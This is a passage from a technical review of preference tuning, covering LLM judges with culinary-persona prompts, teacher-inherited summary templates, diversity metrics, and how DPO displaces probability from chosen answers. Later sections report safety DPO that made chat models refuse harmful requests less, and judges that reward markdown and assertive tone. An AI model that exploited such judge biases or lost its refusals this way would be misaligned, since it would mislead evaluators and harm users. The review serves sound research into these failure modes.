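Neither the five models nor the human reply answers the question about string beans. The human reply recommends roasting potatoes under the bird, so a model can beat this reference without being very helpful. The paper gives a limit of 128 tokens for answers in this test, but the engineering-trained model's answer is about 185 words long. If the limit applied during scoring, the judge probably read answers that were cut off.

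### A judge told to look for a cook's voice

Karouzos and colleagues then gave the judge, GPT-5-nano, new instructions. They told it that it was an expert culinary critic and asked it to consider whether the information was accurate and useful, and whether the answer had a professional culinary persona. A good answer should use common kitchen terms and avoid engineering or scientific jargon.

With these instructions, the cooking win rate of Llama after engineering SFT and DPO fell from 61.45 to 57.62, while that of the pseudo-labelled DPO model rose from 75.52 to 79.00. The gap between them grew from about 14 to 21 points.

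Random mistakes by the judge are an unlikely explanation for both movements. Suppose a judge reverses a fraction $e$ of its verdicts at random. A true win rate $w$ then appears as

$$w' = w(1-e) + (1-w)e$$

If the true win rate is 70 per cent and the judge reverses one verdict in five at random, the measured rate is 62 per cent. Random reversals always pull a win rate towards 50 per cent. A noisier judge would have lowered both scores, and a more careful one would have raised both. Here one fell and the other rose, so the new instructions probably changed what the judge rewarded.

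It is harder to say whether the judge now rewarded answers that suit the forum. Its instructions name the fault that the researchers had already noticed, so a judge that simply follows them would produce this result. The pseudo-labelled model's turkey answer doesn't sound much like a cook either. It describes roasting with vegetables as a common practice and lists what the vegetables might do, as an encyclopedia would. The human replies are casual forum posts, and a judge scoring for a professional persona may mark them down. A formal model would then gain even if people on the forum would rather read the casual reply.

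*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same judge model, GPT-5-nano, to assess imitation of style for copyright purposes. The model applied the instructions consistently, but the study had no expert verdicts to compare with its scores, so it doesn't show that the model judges style well. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of studies in medicine, concludes that model judges don't reliably apply scoring criteria as rules, but follow cues in the text to produce what scoring usually looks like.

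The human check in the 2026 preference-tuning study doesn't settle the matter, because the volunteers answered only the original question about helpfulness and didn't need to know about cooking. Even on that question, individual volunteers disagreed with the judge on 20 to 38 per cent of the cooking pairs. The new instructions changed the balance by about four verdicts in a hundred, which may be a real change but is small compared with the disagreement over what counts as a helpful answer.

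A better test would ask regular readers of the forum the new question. Researchers could also instruct the judge to favour an engineer's persona on the same cooking answers. If the engineering-trained model then gained as easily as it had lost, the judge would be following its instructions regardless of the forum's customs.

### One frame for unrelated articles

The second fault appeared in the pseudo-labelled summarisers, which had the best news scores in the study. Karouzos and colleagues print summaries of three articles, on food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football. All three summaries from the pseudo-labelled DPO model open with "The article discusses" and then report what the author advises, describes or argues. Those from the DPO model trained on Reddit comparisons give direct advice about the food, mention a stray cat on the island and compare two refereeing disputes.

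The three examples make the habit look more general than it is. The frame occurs in about 10 per cent of the pseudo-labelled summaries, compared with 0.2 per cent of both the source-trained models' summaries and the human references. The true share of formulaic summaries could be higher, because counting a single frame misses close variants.

The teacher, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, uses the frame in 10.5 per cent of its summaries, and the student models seem to have copied it at about the same rate. If training had made the students default to a single answer, they should have used the frame much more often than the teacher.

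Other studies have found that models inherit sentence structure too. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) defines a syntactic template as a repeated sequence of parts of speech. For example, "The article discusses a recent trend" and "The author describes a lovely harbour" both follow the template article, noun, verb, article, adjective, noun. The study found 35 templates of five to eight words in OLMo's film-review summaries, and 33 of them also occurred in the model's pretraining data. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that student models keep their teachers' templates, often clearly enough to help identify the teacher.

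Copied formatting could produce a similar result. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) removed the markers left by some teachers' training formats and still found teacher-specific patterns in the students' answers to new prompts. A developer who uses a teacher model for its judgement of content should expect the student to pick up the teacher's phrasing as well.

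### Three measures of variety

Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety, following Kirk and colleagues. They had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles at a temperature of 1.0. They scored each set of 16 on three measures and averaged the scores over the articles.

Syntactic diversity counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ words or tokens. "The bird and the pan" has five words but only four different ones. Long texts repeat more words, so a plain ratio of different n-grams to all n-grams would favour short answers. The expectation-adjusted version corrects for this:

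$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

$N$ is the number of different n-grams, $C$ is the total number of n-grams and $V$ is the vocabulary size. The denominator is the number of different items expected from $C$ random draws. The reported score is the average over n-grams of length one to five. Despite its name, this measure tracks repeated wording, not grammar.

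Semantic diversity compares meanings. A separate model turns each summary into a vector, a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a set of $K$ summaries with vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$, the score is one minus the average cosine over all pairs:

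$$D_{\mathrm{sem}} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

Suppose a model writes three summaries of one article. The first two are nearly alike, with a similarity of 0.9, and the third has a similarity of 0.6 to each of them. The average similarity is 0.7, so the semantic diversity is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If all three had been nearly alike, with similarities of 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92, the average would have been 0.93 and the diversity only 0.07. The calculation is the same for a set of 16 summaries, which has 120 pairs.

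The logical diversity metric uses a model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions raise the score and agreement lowers it. High logical diversity is a bad sign in summaries of a single article, because two contradictory statements can't both be true.

These are the scores for Llama on news articles:

| Training | Syntactic | Semantic | Logical |
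|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit SFT | 0.86 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| Reddit SFT → DPO | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Reddit SFT → PPO | 0.63 | 0.21 | 1.07 |
| Reddit SFT → GRPO | 0.68 | 0.35 | 1.08 |
| News SFT | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| News SFT → DPO | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Pseudo-labelled news, SFT only | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Pseudo-labelled news, SFT → DPO | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pseudo-labelled news, SFT → PPO | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
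| Pseudo-labelled news, SFT → GRPO | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

DPO on Reddit comparisons roughly halved the semantic score, from 0.46 to 0.24. With pseudo-labelling, the score had already fallen to 0.07 after SFT, and it stayed between 0.07 and 0.08 with DPO, KTO and ORPO. Most of the narrowing therefore came from imitating the teacher's summaries, before any preference training.

The results only partly support the conclusion, in the earlier version of the paper, that online training preserves variety. After pseudo-labelling, PPO and GRPO had much higher semantic scores than the offline methods. After Reddit SFT, PPO had the lowest score of all five methods, and KTO, an offline method, had the highest at 0.41. DPO directly after news SFT left all three of Llama's diversity scores unchanged. It had also hardly changed Llama's win rates in the summarisation results, which was puzzling, and the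 unchanged diversity scores strengthen the suspicion that this training run had little effect.

Less variety isn't always worse. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3 through the same sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. On some tasks, variety fell almost entirely because wrong answers disappeared, while on others the correct answers themselves became more alike. The source-trained SFT model won only 36 per cent of its news comparisons, so some of the variety reflected in its semantic score of 0.46 probably came from poor summaries. The Olmo study also found that diversity fell most during SFT when the examples came from only two teachers, but most during DPO when the data was broader. It recommends using more teachers and more styles in the SFT data, which fits the single-teacher results here.

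### Repeated attempts and different articles

All the scores in the table describe repeated attempts at the same article. The shared opening is a resemblance between summaries of different articles, and Kirk and colleagues give separate formulas for the two kinds of variety:

$$\text{per-input} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i), \qquad \text{across-input} = D(\{y_1,\dots,y_N\})$$

$O_i$ is the set of repeated answers to input $i$, $y_i$ is the first answer in that set, and $D$ is any of the three measures. In the experiments, RLHF models gave much less varied answers to the same input than SFT models did. Variety across different inputs fell less, and only on some measures.

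A model could write the same excellent summary every time it was given a particular article, and a different kind of summary for the next article. Its per-input semantic diversity would be zero, but few readers would mind, since they normally see one summary of each article. Another model could vary its facts and wording on every attempt but always begin with the same three words. A person reading twenty of its summaries would notice the repetition, much as people noticed the goblin metaphors in OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

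Semantic diversity would detect the template poorly even when measured across inputs, because summaries about fermented food, a Greek harbour and a disallowed goal differ greatly in meaning whatever their first words are. Counting repeated openings or syntactic templates over many articles is more direct, so the 10 per cent figure is better evidence of the template than the drop to 0.07.

### What model judges notice in style

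Style influences model judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five of them pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold type and lists. On 30 of these pairs, four of the judges chose markdown between 73 and 97 per cent of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53 per cent of the time, and two human annotators averaged 57 per cent. The human sample is small, but the four judges favoured markdown much more than the annotators did.

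The healthcare review describes similar errors. Judges rewarded fluent answers that were factually wrong, mistook clear organisation for completeness and took an assertive tone as a sign of professional credibility. Such a judge would rate highly an answer that numbers the dangers and confidently explains where the fat goes, whoever asked the question.

Model judges do much worse when the obvious signs of quality are gone. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) assembled 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, screened to remove errors and large differences in length. Trained annotators had preferred one text in each pair for its creativity, style or emotional effect. Fourteen model judges picked the same text 53.9 per cent of the time on average, barely better than guessing, and the best result was 68.7 per cent. One specialised reward model that reasons before it scores reached 81.8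 per cent in English, so the human preferences weren't random. The judges included Claude 4 and o3, and newer models may do better. The study also tested judgements of creative quality, which differs from the customs of a cooking forum.

A judge model may not recognise a quality just because the prompt names it. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested two families of small models at successive stages of training. They showed each model a short story beside the same words in random order. When asked which text was better, every model usually chose the intact story. When asked which was more creative, both pretrained models passed the test, but every model with further training failed. One of these preferred the scrambled words 87 per cent of the time. GPT-5-nano is a different kind of judge, but before trusting its judgements with the culinary prompt, it would be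 sensible to check that it prefers a good cook's reply to an obviously unsuitable one.

Training made the models' own stories more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini also checked for a more worrying effect, that training taught the models to prefer predictable stories when judging. They found no clear sign of this, and estimated that any shift was at most about 3 percentage points on an average pair. Training did make the judges more sensitive to length and to the order of the two stories. If these findings apply more widely, a judge may accept templated writing without preferring it.

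The choice of criteria can also decide which model wins. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a study of marketing ideas, found that instructions favouring clarity, brevity and structure helped models such as o3. Rankings by model judges agreed weakly with those by human panels. The rank correlation was typically 0.35 or less, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the judge often changed the order too.

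A more capable judge may not help if it lacks the relevant material. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what three judges could see on seven benchmarks. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, but the material they were shown mattered more than the choice of judge. When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the requirements, its answers to instructions and questions ended up worse than the originals. The researchers work for a company, Hosho, and did not test the customs of online forums, but their result suggests showing the cooking judge replies that the forum's readers liked instead of a description of the desired persona. A judge of news summaries would need to see summaries of several articles at once, because a single article and its two summaries can't show whether the model has used the same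 opening elsewhere.

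## A ten-answer model that shows where the probability goes

DPO's loss can fall while both the chosen and the rejected answer become less probable. The lost probability must then go to other answers, whose quality nobody has judged.

### A better loss with two less likely answers

Take a single pair with $\beta = 0.1$. Before training, the model is identical to its reference model, so the margin between the two implicit rewards is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. Suppose that training lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and that of the rejected answer by 30. Then

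$$m = 0.1 \times \big[(-5) - (-30)\big] = 2.5, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(2.5) \approx 0.079$$

where $m$ is the margin. The loss has fallen by almost nine tenths, yet the chosen answer is now about 148 times less probable than it was. If the chosen answer had gained 5 and the rejected one had lost 20, the loss would be exactly the same.

When a 200-token answer becomes 148 times less probable, each token becomes only about 2.5 per cent less probable on average, and a reader might never notice the difference. Which answers gained probability matters more.

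### Four prompts and ten answers

A language model has too many possible answers to track the probability of each, so *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with only ten. A three-layer network receives one of four prompts and gives each answer a probability. Answers 1 to 4 are the chosen ones, one for each prompt, and answers 5 to 8 are the rejected ones. Answers 9 and 10 never occur in the training pairs. A first training stage, which stands in for SFT, gives each of the first eight answers a probability of 0.12 and leaves 0.04 for the last two together.

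Early in DPO training, the chosen answers gain probability and the rejected ones lose it, as intended. Later in the run of 2,000 passes through the data, the chosen answers decline too, and the two unseen answers gain. Yan and colleagues describe this course by three properties:

- The probability of a rejected answer changes much faster than that of a chosen one (drastic drop).
- Training gradually stops improving the chosen answers and only suppresses the rejected ones (degradation).
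- Probability spreads to answers outside the training data (dispersion).

Their explanation starts from the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in some quantity. Writing $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ for the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, their derivatives simplify to

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_w}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_l} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_l}$$

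The gradient on the rejected answer divided by the gradient on the chosen answer is $-\pi_w/\pi_l$. When both answers have a probability of 0.12, the two gradients are equal in size. Once the chosen answer has reached 0.4 and the rejected one has fallen to 0.001, the gradient on the rejected answer is 400 times as large. As $\pi_l$ approaches zero, the gradient on the rejected answer grows without limit and the gradient on the chosen answer vanishes. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO ends up acting almost entirely on the rejected answers.

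### What the exploding gradient depends on

The explosion disappears if we measure the same changes in log-probabilities. By the chain rule, each derivative is then multiplied by its own probability:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi_w} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi_l} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)$$

These two gradients are equal and opposite throughout training, and both shrink as the margin grows. In the worked example, their size falls from 0.05 at the start to about 0.0076 when the margin reaches 2.5. The derivative with respect to $\pi_l$ is huge only because $\pi_l$ has become so small that a tiny absolute change in it is a large relative change.

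Yan and colleagues concede part of this in an appendix. They find that the gradients on single-token scores have the same scale for both answers, and argue that the problem still arises over whole sequences. Their comparison with reward models has the same weakness. They show that a reward model's gradients are balanced and infer that it escapes the three properties, but they differentiate with respect to the rewards, and DPO's gradients are just as balanced with respect to its implicit rewards. A sounder distinction is that a reward model's scores don't have to add up to one, so lowering one answer's score doesn't raise another's.

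The chosen answer's decline therefore needs a different explanation, and a formula in a paper on a modified loss supplies one. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, work out how one small training step changes the chosen answer's log-probability. For ordinary DPO it comes to

$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the directions of weight change that make the chosen and the rejected answer, respectively, more probable. The first term in the brackets always raises the probability of the chosen answer. The second is the overlap between the two directions. If the overlap is larger than the first term, lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of the chosen one.

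Yang and colleagues found this overlap to be positive in 71.4 per cent of pairs from the test portion of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, although a positive overlap may only slow the chosen answer's rise in probability. In one pair they print, the chosen answer differs from the rejected one only in calling Dan "the protagonist" and putting an article before "coke".

The late decline in the toy model must come from the weights that its prompts and answers share. If the model had a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer to every prompt, the brackets in the formula would equal $1 - \pi_w + \pi_l$, which is never negative, so DPO could not lower the chosen answer's probability.

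### How the softmax concentrates probability

Overlap explains why a chosen answer can lose probability but not where the probability goes. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace this to the softmax, the last step in a language model's calculation. For every possible next token $i$, the network produces a score $z_i$, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

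$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A training step of size $s$ that pushes down token $y$ lowers its score by $s(1-p_y)$ and raises the score of every other token $i$ by $s\,p_i$, so the most likely of them gets the largest rise. Because the probabilities add up to one, tokens with smaller rises can lose probability even though their scores went up.

Suppose a model continues "The turkey is in the" and has only four words to choose from. The table shows the effect of one step with $s = 1$.

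| Next word | Before | After pushing down "piano" | After pushing down "oven" |
|---|---|---|---|
| oven | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| pan | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| garden | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| piano | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down "piano" lowers its probability by less than 0.01 but raises the probability of "oven" by 0.10. Nearly all of that increase comes from "pan" and "garden", which were reasonable words that the training step did not target. Pushing down "oven" instead makes the distribution more even.

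Ren and Sutherland call the first case the squeezing effect. They prove that when training pushes down a token, that token always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains. Whether the rest gain or lose depends on the distribution, and in a sharply peaked one they all lose. In a simulation with 50 classes, they pushed down a class whose probability was about 0.00001. The top class gained a lot of probability, and even the next most likely classes lost some.

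The softmax also creates an imbalance between the chosen and rejected answers, whichever variable is used. The gradient on a token's own score is proportional to $1-p$. This factor is only 0.05 for a chosen token with probability 0.95, but 0.999 for a rejected token with probability 0.001. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, similarly reports that an easily recognised bad answer can still contribute a disproportionately large part of the gradient when the loss is already small.

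The proof covers only the downward push. When the chosen and rejected answers share preceding text, the upward push on the chosen token cancels much of the squeezing. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to dominate once the two answers diverge, and leave the interaction of the two pushes to later work.

They also looked for the effect in real models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained on 5,000 preference pairs at a time. During DPO they tracked the probability of the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions and random text. Nearly all of these became less likely. To find where the probability went, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position in each chosen answer. The total of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. During SFT, the log-probability of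 the chosen answers had risen less, from −130 to −90.

A model that gives this much probability to its top token has fewer likely ways to depart from a phrase it has just used, which could explain the repetitive text some models produce after DPO. The evidence for this last step is thin. Ren and Sutherland print two examples of repetitive output and say, without giving a count, that it was less common under a modified training procedure. They also calculated their total along the text of the chosen answers, so it doesn't describe text the model would write by itself.

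*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four explanations for likelihood displacement other than squeezing: similarity between the two answers, the state of the model after SFT, limited model capacity, and interference between training examples. These can operate together, and similarity and interference both involve the overlap term in the formula above.

### Pairs the model wrote and pairs from elsewhere

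Answers that the model wrote are on-policy, and answers from people or other models are off-policy. This differs from the distinction between online and offline training, because a developer can collect the model's answers once and train on them offline as a fixed set. An on-policy rejected answer resembles "oven" in the table, while an off-policy one is more likely to resemble "piano".

In the toy model, Yan and colleagues varied whether the chosen and rejected answers were on-policy, with an initial probability of 0.12, or off-policy, with 0.02. When both started at 0.12, the best answer peaked at a probability of about 0.6 and little probability reached the unseen answers. The three properties were more pronounced in the other three combinations.

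However, the comparison also changes the starting probability of the two unseen answers. If all eight trained answers start at 0.02, the unseen answers must start with 0.84 between them. This makes them by far the most likely answers before DPO begins, and the squeezing effect would shift probability to them for that reason alone.

The same four combinations gave a less tidy result in real language models. Yan and colleagues trained two Baichuan models, with 13 and 33 billion parameters, on pairs built from MATH, a set of mathematics problems. For the on-policy answers, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight attempts by the 33B model. The 13B model trained on the same attempts, so its "on-policy" answers came from the larger model. Off-policy chosen answers were the dataset's own solutions, and off-policy rejected answers came from a smaller Qwen model. GPT-4 then marked the tuned models'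 answers on MATH and on SuperCLUE-Math, a mathematics test not used in training. The table gives the percentage of answers with full marks.

| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
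| On-policy | Off-policy | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

Fully on-policy pairs did best in every comparison except on SuperCLUE with the 33B model, where fully off-policy pairs tied with them. The theory doesn't explain that tie. The four datasets also differ in content, since a textbook solution teaches different things than a model's own attempt, so initial probability may not fully explain the results.

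The recorded probabilities fit the proposed mechanism even less well. The chosen answers lost probability only in the fully on-policy runs, which scored best. They gained probability in the other three combinations, for both models. A fall in the chosen answer's probability is therefore a poor warning sign by itself. Yan and colleagues instead stress the rejected answers, whose probability fell most slowly in the on-policy runs. But for the 13B model, the second-slowest fall came with fully off-policy pairs, which also gave its worst scores on both tests.

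Ren and Sutherland tested the idea more directly by making the rejected answers more likely before DPO began. They ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers, then ordinary DPO. Before DPO, this model won about 47 per cent of comparisons against one with normal SFT. After two passes of DPO, it won 65 per cent according to GPT-3.5 and 52 per cent according to Claude 3 Haiku. After four passes, it won 69 and 60 per cent. Its most likely tokens also gained probability more slowly than the other model's. The test used one model with 1.8 billion parameters, and the comparison left out degenerate answers, which are the failure that squeezing should produce.

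Training on fresh on-policy answers doesn't fully remove the problem. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and defines a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update.

### Changes to the loss and their costs

The simplest fix is to add an SFT term, $-\gamma \log \pi_w$, to the DPO loss. Its gradient with respect to the chosen answer's log-probability has magnitude $\gamma$, whatever the margin. In the worked example, the magnitude of the corresponding DPO gradient has shrunk to 0.0076, so the SFT gradient would be larger even at $\gamma = 0.01$.

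Yan and colleagues recommend this term but report no language-model score for it. The nearest measurement is their test of SLiC, another preference method whose loss contains an SFT term. On the 33B model, SLiC earned full marks on 29.3 per cent of MATH problems and 79.7 per cent of SuperCLUE problems, compared with 29.9 and 80.2 per cent for DPO. They also report that DPO beat SLiC at writing poems to strict formal rules. An SFT term doesn't guarantee success on new inputs either. ORPO, which has one, was the only method in the Reddit-to-news experiments that failed to raise Llama's news score after Reddit SFT, although it raised OLMo's the most.

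A second fix pushes the rejected answer's probability down less strongly. Flex-DPO, from Yan and colleagues, uses separate values of $\beta$ for the chosen and rejected answers. With 0.1 for the chosen answer and 0.08 for the rejected one, the 33B model earned full marks on 30.1 per cent of MATH problems and 81.2 per cent of SuperCLUE problems. These results are 0.2 and 1.0 points higher than DPO's, which is within the sampling error of tests with 2,000 and 1,072 problems. In poem writing, scores fell again when the rejected answer's $\beta$ went below about 0.08.

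DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor $f$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - f\,\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

With a fixed $f$, this is the same loss as Flex-DPO, whose values of 0.1 and 0.08 correspond to $f = 0.8$. Yang and colleagues prove that, when the two answers overlap as they do in most of their pairs, a smaller $f$ makes the chosen answer more probable after one step but makes the model worse at telling the two answers apart.

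Their results show the price. They trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B on UltraFeedback and scored them on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation that GPT-4o marked out of ten:

| Loss | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.513 | 6.875 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.5$ | 6.118 | 6.150 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.8$ | 6.731 | 6.869 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.9$ | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | 6.444 | 6.875 |

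Of the ten fixed values of $f$ that Yang and colleagues tried, three beat DPO on Llama and none did on Qwen. Versions that changed $f$ gradually during training did somewhat better, with a best score of 7.044 on Qwen. When they set $f$ to 1.05, increasing the weight on rejected answers by 5 per cent, Llama soon produced unreadable text. This is the most vivid evidence here that pushing down rejected answers can do serious damage.

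They also report a perplexity on the chosen answers of 4.475 for DPO-Shift and 18.996 for DPO. Perplexity is high when a model gives a text little probability, so the lower figure confirms that the modified loss keeps the chosen answers likely. It does not separately measure the quality of what the model writes.

More recent proposals change other parts of training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence behind DPO with a different measure of distance. The resulting loss reduced displacement and was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks, but the main evaluation used one model and one dataset. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) uses the model's current probabilities for the rejected answer to detect squeezing. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the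 optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into new weights) rather than the loss or the data.

### From training prompts to new domains

Displacement also affects prompts the model wasn't trained on. Yang and colleagues found that DPO lowered the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected answers on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, though these came from the same dataset as the training prompts.

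The closest result to a failure on a new domain comes from the 33B Baichuan model. Training it with off-policy chosen answers and on-policy rejected ones raised its score from 25.7 to 29.2 on MATH, the source of the training data, but lowered it from 79.5 to 72.2 on SuperCLUE. That drop is too large to be sampling noise. However, both tests use mathematics problems, and Yan and colleagues did not track where the probability went on SuperCLUE. Squeezing may have caused the drop, but that is an inference, as is extending the explanation to a shift as wide as that from forum posts to news.

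*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) gives some indirect support. It separates DPO's loss into the part that raises chosen answers and the part that lowers rejected ones. The lowering part had no clear effect of its own on the study's targets for familiar data, but later in training it shaped the model's behaviour on out-of-distribution data. Such an effect can be good or bad.

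Yang and colleagues also trained models on UltraFeedback and tested them on questions from another dataset, Capybara. They report that DPO-Shift beat DPO when $f$ was close to one. However, they gave their judge the dataset's reference answer and told it to consider which response was closer in meaning, which favours a loss designed to keep such answers likely.

Researchers have linked displacement to more specific harms, including weaker refusals and a falling probability of the end-of-sequence token. But DPO on Reddit comparisons raised the win rate of Llama's news summaries, even though it also made them less varied, as expected from squeezing. The outcome probably depends on what the model favoured before DPO. If its most likely summary of a news article is already decent, concentrating probability on that summary does little harm.

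## Models that refuse less after safety preference training

Displacement is more dangerous when probability shifts from a refusal to a harmful reply. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train two chat models solely to refuse harmful requests, and both refused less often afterwards. Karouzos and colleagues later found that DPO undid most of another model's safety gains, though the cause is less clear.

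### One prompt and one word

Razin and colleagues began with the Persona dataset, in which each prompt contains a statement and asks whether the model would say it. They used 1,000 prompts about whether the ends justify the means. After a light round of SFT on one-word answers, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, with one chosen word and one rejected word. They repeated this with ten randomly drawn prompts and discarded any run in which the loss ever rose, so unstable training can't explain the results.

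| Model | Chosen word | Rejected word | Largest fall in the chosen word's probability | Gaining words with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

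These falls are measured from a peak to a later low, not from the start of training to the end. For example, OLMo's probability of "Yes" started at about 0.09, rose to 0.96 and ended at 0.27. In at least four of the six cases, the chosen word was more probable after 100 steps of DPO than before it. Razin and colleagues define displacement as a fall between the start and end of training, so those cases don't meet their definition over the full run.

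Much of the lost probability went to other spellings of the chosen word, such as "yes" without a capital. Words with a different meaning gained probability mainly when the chosen and rejected words were similar. When OLMo learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by an average of 0.40 in the first five steps, and "Yes" was among the three biggest gainers in all eight runs that Razin and colleagues kept. By step 25 it was no longer in the top three, and two variants of "no" had together gained almost 0.99. With IPO, a related loss, and a lower learning rate, "Yes" was still up by 0.50 at step 25 but was out of the top three by step 100.

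The move towards the opposite meaning was therefore temporary. It could still matter in practice, because ordinary preference tuning uses each pair only once or a few times and may stop before the model recovers.

### How the opposite word can gain

At each position, a language model condenses the text so far into a vector $h$, its hidden embedding. Every word $z$ in the vocabulary has a vector $W_z$ too, and the word's score is the inner product $W_z \cdot h$. A DPO step on a single word moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. For a step of size $s$, the score of every word changes by

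$$\Delta z = s\, W_z \cdot (W_w - W_l)$$

Suppose that each word has only two coordinates, one for denial and one for emphasis. Let "No" be $(2, 0)$, "Never" $(3, 2)$ and "Yes" $(-2, 0)$. "No" minus "Never" is $(-1, -2)$, so a step with $s = 0.5$ has this effect:

| Word | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1.0 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Never | −3.5 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
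| Yes | +1.0 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

"No" is now about 65 times as likely as "Never", up from about 5 times, so the DPO loss has fallen. But "Never" is the stronger denial, and moving the model away from it has also moved the model towards "Yes". Training a real model also adjusts the word vectors, which favours the chosen word.

Razin and colleagues found that, in all six word pairs they tested, the difference between the two words' vectors was mostly at right angles to the chosen word's vector, which leaves room for words with other meanings to gain probability. The imbalance was greatest for Gemma's "No" and "Never", where the difference measured 3.14 at right angles to the chosen word's vector and 0.16 along it. Yet affirmative words were seldom among the words that gained most in Gemma, so this geometry allows the shift but doesn't guarantee it.

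The explanation requires $h$ to move. Razin and colleagues prove that in this one-word setting, the chosen word can't lose probability if $h$ stays fixed, so the squeezing effect alone doesn't account for displacement.

### A score for similar answers

With longer answers, displacement also depends on how similar the hidden embeddings of the two answers are. Razin and colleagues measure this with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

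$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings at all positions in the chosen and the rejected answer, respectively. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. In the exact formula for the change in probability, each product of two embeddings has its own coefficient. The CHES score sets all these coefficients to one, although only about 69 per cent of them were positive in practice.

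To test the score, Razin and colleagues trained models on 512 UltraFeedback pairs from each of five CHES levels. The chosen answers always lost more probability at higher levels, and at the lowest level they gained probability. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

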